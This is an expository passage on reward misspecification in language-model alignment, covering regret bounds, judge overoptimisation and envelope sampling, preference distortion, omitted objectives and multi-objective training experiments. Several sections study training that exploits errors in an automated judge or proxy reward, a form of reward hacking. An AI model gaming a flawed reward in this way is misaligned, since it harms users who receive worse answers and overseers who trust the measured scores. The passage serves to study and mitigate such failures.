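Write U(π) for the true utility of policy π and Û(π) for its measured utility. Let π* be the policy that is truly best, π̂ the policy that training produced, and E the largest difference between Û and U over all policies. The true loss splits into three parts:

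U(π*) − U(π̂) = [U(π*) − Û(π*)] + [Û(π*) − Û(π̂)] + [Û(π̂) − U(π̂)].

The first and last brackets are at most E each. The middle one is at most the measured regret, because π* cannot score higher on Û than the policy that maximises Û. Therefore

true loss ≤ measured regret + 2E.

E counts twice because the measurement may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the trained one.

For a weighted sum, E has two sources. If the true weights and values are w and V, and the designers use ŵ and V̂, then

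ŵ·V̂ − w·V = ŵ·(V̂ − V) + (ŵ − w)·V.

The first term, the reward error, is at most the largest error on any one objective. The second, the weight error, is at most the L1 distance between the weights if all values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the measured regret is 0.01, the reward error is at most 0.05 and the L1 distance is 0.2. Then E is at most 0.25, and the true loss is only guaranteed to be at most 0.51, about half the scale. Training until the measured regret reached zero would lower that bound to 0.50.

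The guarantee can be tightened to 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.31. The same wrong weights apply to both policies, so under the earlier bound on the loss from wrong weights, the 0.2 counts once instead of twice. No smaller bound holds in general, as the following example shows. Suppose one policy is worth (1, 0) and another (0, 1), the true weights are (0.345, 0.655), and the designers use (0.445, 0.555). If they also overrate the first policy by 0.05 on each objective and underrate the second by the same amount, the first policy has a measured regret of 0.01 and a true loss of 0.31.

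These figures are upper limits, and the actual loss can be zero. If the designers use weights of (0.7, 0.3) for the chatbot and the true weights are (0.6, 0.4), style A is best under both. It stays ahead even if every measured score is wrong by 0.05, so a chatbot that always uses A loses nothing. Errors that raise all policies' scores equally are also harmless, because only differences between policies affect the choice.

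### Why a small average error is not enough

E is the largest error over all policies, but developers usually know only a reward model's average error on a set of sample answers. Training then favors answers with high scores, including those the reward model overrates.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model almost always gives good answers, with a true reward of 0, and rarely gives bad ones, with a true reward of −1. An automated judge scores the bad answers above the good ones. Suppose bad answers make up 0.1% of the model's output and the judge gives them +1. The judge's mean squared error is then only 0.004. The table shows what happens when developers train the model on the judge's scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

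| Strength of the penalty | Bad answers after training | Judge's overestimate of the trained model | Upper limit on the overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.91 | 1.91 |

The last column uses a bound from Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They prove that the reward error under the trained policy is at most

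√(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error on the training data),

where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the data on which developers trained the reward model. In the example, the first factor rises from about 1 to 30 as the penalty weakens. Staying near the original model therefore limits how much training can magnify the judge's errors. It also limits real improvement. A rare answer that truly was one point better than the rest would likewise rise only from 0.1% to 0.3% of the output under the strongest penalty.

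Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the regret itself. If β is the strength of the penalty, h the true reward and r the reward used in training, the regret is at most

(1/(2β)) · C · Var(h − r),

where the variance is taken over the answers that people checked. The coverage factor C is the highest ratio between the probability of an answer under the models that training might produce and its probability among the checked answers. With β = 0.1 and checks on the original model's output, C is about 957 and the bound is 19, while the actual regret is 1.6. The bound is loose, but it identifies the problem, which is that people rarely check the answers that matter most after training.

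Their remedy, envelope sampling, collects human labels on answers that a model trained on the judge's scores would give, with extra weight on its rarer answers. Suppose the bad answers come in 100 equally common varieties and each label corrects the judge on only one answer. By their theorem, even with 71,000 labels on the original model's output, there is a 95% probability that the trained model would still give bad answers at least 73% of the time. About 1,540 labels from envelope sampling would correct all 100 varieties with the same probability, provided the method allows for errors as large as the judge's. A real judge would probably generalise from one label to similar answers, so the difference should be smaller in practice. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, envelope sampling reduced this kind of exploitation, while labelling the original model's output did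 not.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead reuses the existing labels. It retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to the labelled answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting cannot help with answers that nobody labelled.

In sequential problems, a reward error in a single state can make the policy with the best measured performance a bad one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through an intermediate state on the way to its goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time elsewhere before it can try again. If the designers mistakenly assign a reward of M/20 to the intermediate state, the policy with the highest measured average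 reward stays there forever, because the agent collects this smaller reward at every step.

### Training for low regret under uncertain rewards

Developers can also allow for reward errors during training. The usual robust approach maximises a policy's lowest value across the plausible rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead uses minimax regret, which minimises the policy's largest regret across those rewards.

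The two approaches differ if the chatbot is scored on helpfulness alone and the four scores may be wrong by up to 0.5 in total. Maximising the worst-case value gives an even mixture of A and B, because the whole error might fall on A and lower its score from 0.9 to 0.4. But B would then be the best style, at 0.5, so always using A would score only 0.1 less than the best style. Minimising the worst-case regret therefore gives a mixture of 90% A and 10% B, which scores at most 0.09 less than the best style.

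Wang and colleagues tested their method, which minimizes worst-case regret, on a language model, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. The highest reward it reached on held-out prompts was 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods (GRPO and PPO). The usual robust approach, which maximizes worst-case value, did worse than both, reaching only 0.79.

### Distortion

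Pooling comparisons from people who disagree creates an error that more data cannot remove. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this error by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means people get half the average utility they could have had. For each training method, they look for the highest distortion over all populations, assuming unlimited comparisons.

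The analysis applies the Bradley–Terry model to each user separately. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the difference between two answers' utilities by a factor s. The larger s is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. If a user picks an answer with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of such choices, s is about 4.6.

Suppose that 20% of the chatbot's users value style A at 1 and style C at 0, while the other 80% value C at 0.12 and A at 0. The average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.096 for C. When users compare the two styles, the minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority chooses C 63% of the time, so C wins 51% overall. A method that uses only the pooled results picks C, with a distortion of 2.1. The minority's preference is about eight times as strong as the majority's, but each minority member moves the win rate only 3.6 times as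 much as each majority member, because the probability of choosing A cannot exceed 1.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2)·(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

which is 2.34 for s = 4.6. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, always meets this limit. The table compares it with RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

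| Method | No limit on leaving the reference model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 at s = 4.6, about s/2 for large s | the same |
| RLHF and DPO | at most 5.5 at s = 4.6, at least about s for large s | can grow exponentially with s |

The exponential case needs an unusual set of comparisons. Suppose 96% of users value three answers at 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 4% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all comparisons involve the third answer, but the reference model almost never gives it, and the KL limit keeps it rare. With s = 4.6, the second answer beats the third 4.9% of the time, and the first beats it 4.6% of the time. RLHF therefore gives the second answer a higher reward than the first and trains the model to use it. The second answer's average utility is 0.04, while the first answer's is 0.21, about five times as much. Nash learning would choose the first answer,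 which wins 70% of direct comparisons with the second.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that the exponential growth comes from this mismatch between the compared answers and the reference model's answers, not from RLHF itself. They prove that, for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, distortion in a representative case grows as s·B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the log-ratio of the two distributions. If the distributions match, distortion is of order s, which is the best possible rate.

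This seems to favour collecting comparisons on the reference model's own output, while the work on envelope sampling favours labelling answers that the reference model rarely gives. The two recommendations address different errors. Comparisons on the reference model's own output help when a single reward has to summarise people who disagree, and labels on rare answers help when a judge is wrong about answers that training will make common. Developers who face both problems need both kinds of data.

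Distortion also assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's. If 0.12 meant as much to the majority as 1 does to the minority, C would be the better choice, but people's comparisons between options are not enough to determine whether this is the case.

### Measured distortion in groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion directly. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and gave each learner one simulated comparison per person. They defined six overlapping groups by traits such as age and coffee expertise, and the benchmark for each group was the single mixture of coffees that was best for it. A second test used a language model's ratings of six answers to one question, given from the points of view of 16 invented people.

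| Method | Worst group, coffee | Worst group, answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| All options equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In these tests, people always chose the option they rated higher, so s was infinite and the worst-case bound gave no guarantee. The measured distortion was still modest. With s = 4, the group-based method had a distortion of 1.09 on the coffee data, compared with a worst-case limit of 2.07.

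In the coffee test, Nash learning trained on everyone's comparisons raised average utility but still lowered it for several groups, and its worst-off group did worse than if everyone had received a coffee at random. The group-based method avoids this by learning a mixture for each group and giving each person a weighted combination of their groups' mixtures. In the chatbot example, a system that could tell the two groups apart would give A to the minority and C to the majority, for an average utility of 0.296, which is higher than any single policy can achieve.

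### Objectives that nobody listed

Leaving out an objective is a weight error, because it in effect gives that objective a weight of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how much damage this can do. In their model, people care about many attributes of the world, but the designers give the agent a proxy utility that covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once the agent has used up any spare resources, it can improve the attributes in the proxy only by taking resources from the ones it omits.

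Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the proxy covers only the first two. As the system shifts resources to those two, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. The proxy rises throughout, so measured regret keeps shrinking even though people end up worse off than they started.

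Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that continued optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level under these conditions:

- utility and resource use both rise with every attribute,
- the agent raises the proxy as far as resources allow,
- changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes utility arbitrarily low, and
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

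The last condition matters most for the chatbot. If an omitted objective has a true weight of 0.2 and all scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy with no measured regret loses at most 0.2. The theorem's unlimited loss requires an attribute that can get worse without limit. Designers who score every objective from 0 to 1 rule this out by assumption. But a scale that gives a rude answer and a lethal one similar scores would hide the harm the theorem describes.

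The paper also considers two remedies. One is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy also matches people's utility for the listed attributes, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange for attributes that nobody has listed. A KL penalty only approximates it, since a small change in a model's overall output can include a large change in one attribute. The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever people currently care about most, relative to the resources it uses. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the agent may destroy resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

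### Language models trained with several rewards

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, come close to directly testing the effect of leaving out an objective. They trained a small language model (Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters) to solve mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They then repeated the training with one reward at a time.

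| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.535 |
| Clarity | 0.134 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 |
| All three, added up | 0.359 |

Accuracy was about 0.02 before training. Training for clarity alone raised it somewhat, so leaving accuracy out of the training objective did not always lower it. Training for conciseness alone reduced it to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies once resources are scarce, but a model that starts this weak can still improve on several objectives at once.

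Including an objective did not fully protect it either. With all three rewards, accuracy rose to about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, while clarity and conciseness improved. Across ten training methods and three small models, 19 of 30 runs showed such a decline, always in accuracy. The model mattered more than the method, since 18 of the 19 declines were in the two Qwen2.5 models and only one was in Qwen3. On a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about four. They became more faithful to the source, but the share of its content they covered fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

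Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a simple rule. For a small training step of size η, the change in objective i is approximately

η · Cov(rᵢ, s),

where rᵢ is the reward on that objective, s is now the combined score, and the covariance is taken over the model's current answers. An objective improves if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on it. For a chatbot that uses its four styles equally often, harmlessness has a variance of 0.065 and a covariance of −0.0575 with helpfulness. If the designers leave harmlessness out, it falls from the first step. If they include it, it rises as long as helpfulness has less than about 53% of the weight.

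The rule describes one step at a time, so it does not predict where training ends. It correctly flagged a decline in helpfulness on an instruction-following task, but missed the late fall in mathematical accuracy. Lu and Jiang also built a controller that raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.44, but conciseness fell somewhat. The controller could not prevent the collapse on the summarisation task.

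Giving an objective more weight does not always improve results on that objective. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to produce diagrams of business processes, with rewards for three kinds of quality. Giving one of them three times the weight of the others did not improve it. With one Qwen model, the diagrams became easier to understand but followed the formal rules less well, whichever quality had the extra weight.

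*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) studied the range of stances a model expresses. The training rewarded one stance on one dimension, while a second dimension had a target spread of stances. The model moved closer to the target spread on the second dimension, but its answers on the first, which had no such target, still collapsed towards the rewarded stance.

### When practice beats the bounds

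All these bounds describe worst cases, so current methods may do better than the bounds suggest. The coffee ratings support this, as do the Qwen3 models, most of which improved on every objective under the same training that hurt Qwen2.5. But a loose bound is not evidence of good results, so developers who want to claim that a model does better than its guarantee have to measure the model itself.

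The most direct measurement uses human ratings instead of a reward model. If people rate 1,000 answers from each of two chatbots on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in average quality is known to within about 0.04, which is far more informative than a guarantee of 0.51. The answers must come from the trained models, since accuracy on older answers is weak evidence about the new ones. The comparison covers only the policies someone thought to include, so it can reveal that a policy is worse than one of them but cannot prove that no better policy exists.

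Evaluators should break averages down by group and collect ratings of how good each answer is, not just which one is better. Such ratings would have exposed the problem in the two-group example, where C won the comparisons even though its average utility was half of A's. They still require an assumption about how to compare one person's rating scale with another's.

Developers can test for neglected objectives by tracking qualities that they deliberately left out of training. They should also know how strongly the listed objectives conflict, because good results are easy to get when they hardly conflict. Lee and colleagues, who developed MAESTRO, checked how often two reward models ranked the same pair of answers in the same order. On a summarisation task, rewards for quality and faithfulness agreed on 44% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, and neither method they compared produced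 much of a trade-off. For the chatbot's four styles, helpfulness and harmlessness rank only one of the six pairs in the same order, B and D.

Rare failures are the hardest to rule out by sampling. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous answer.
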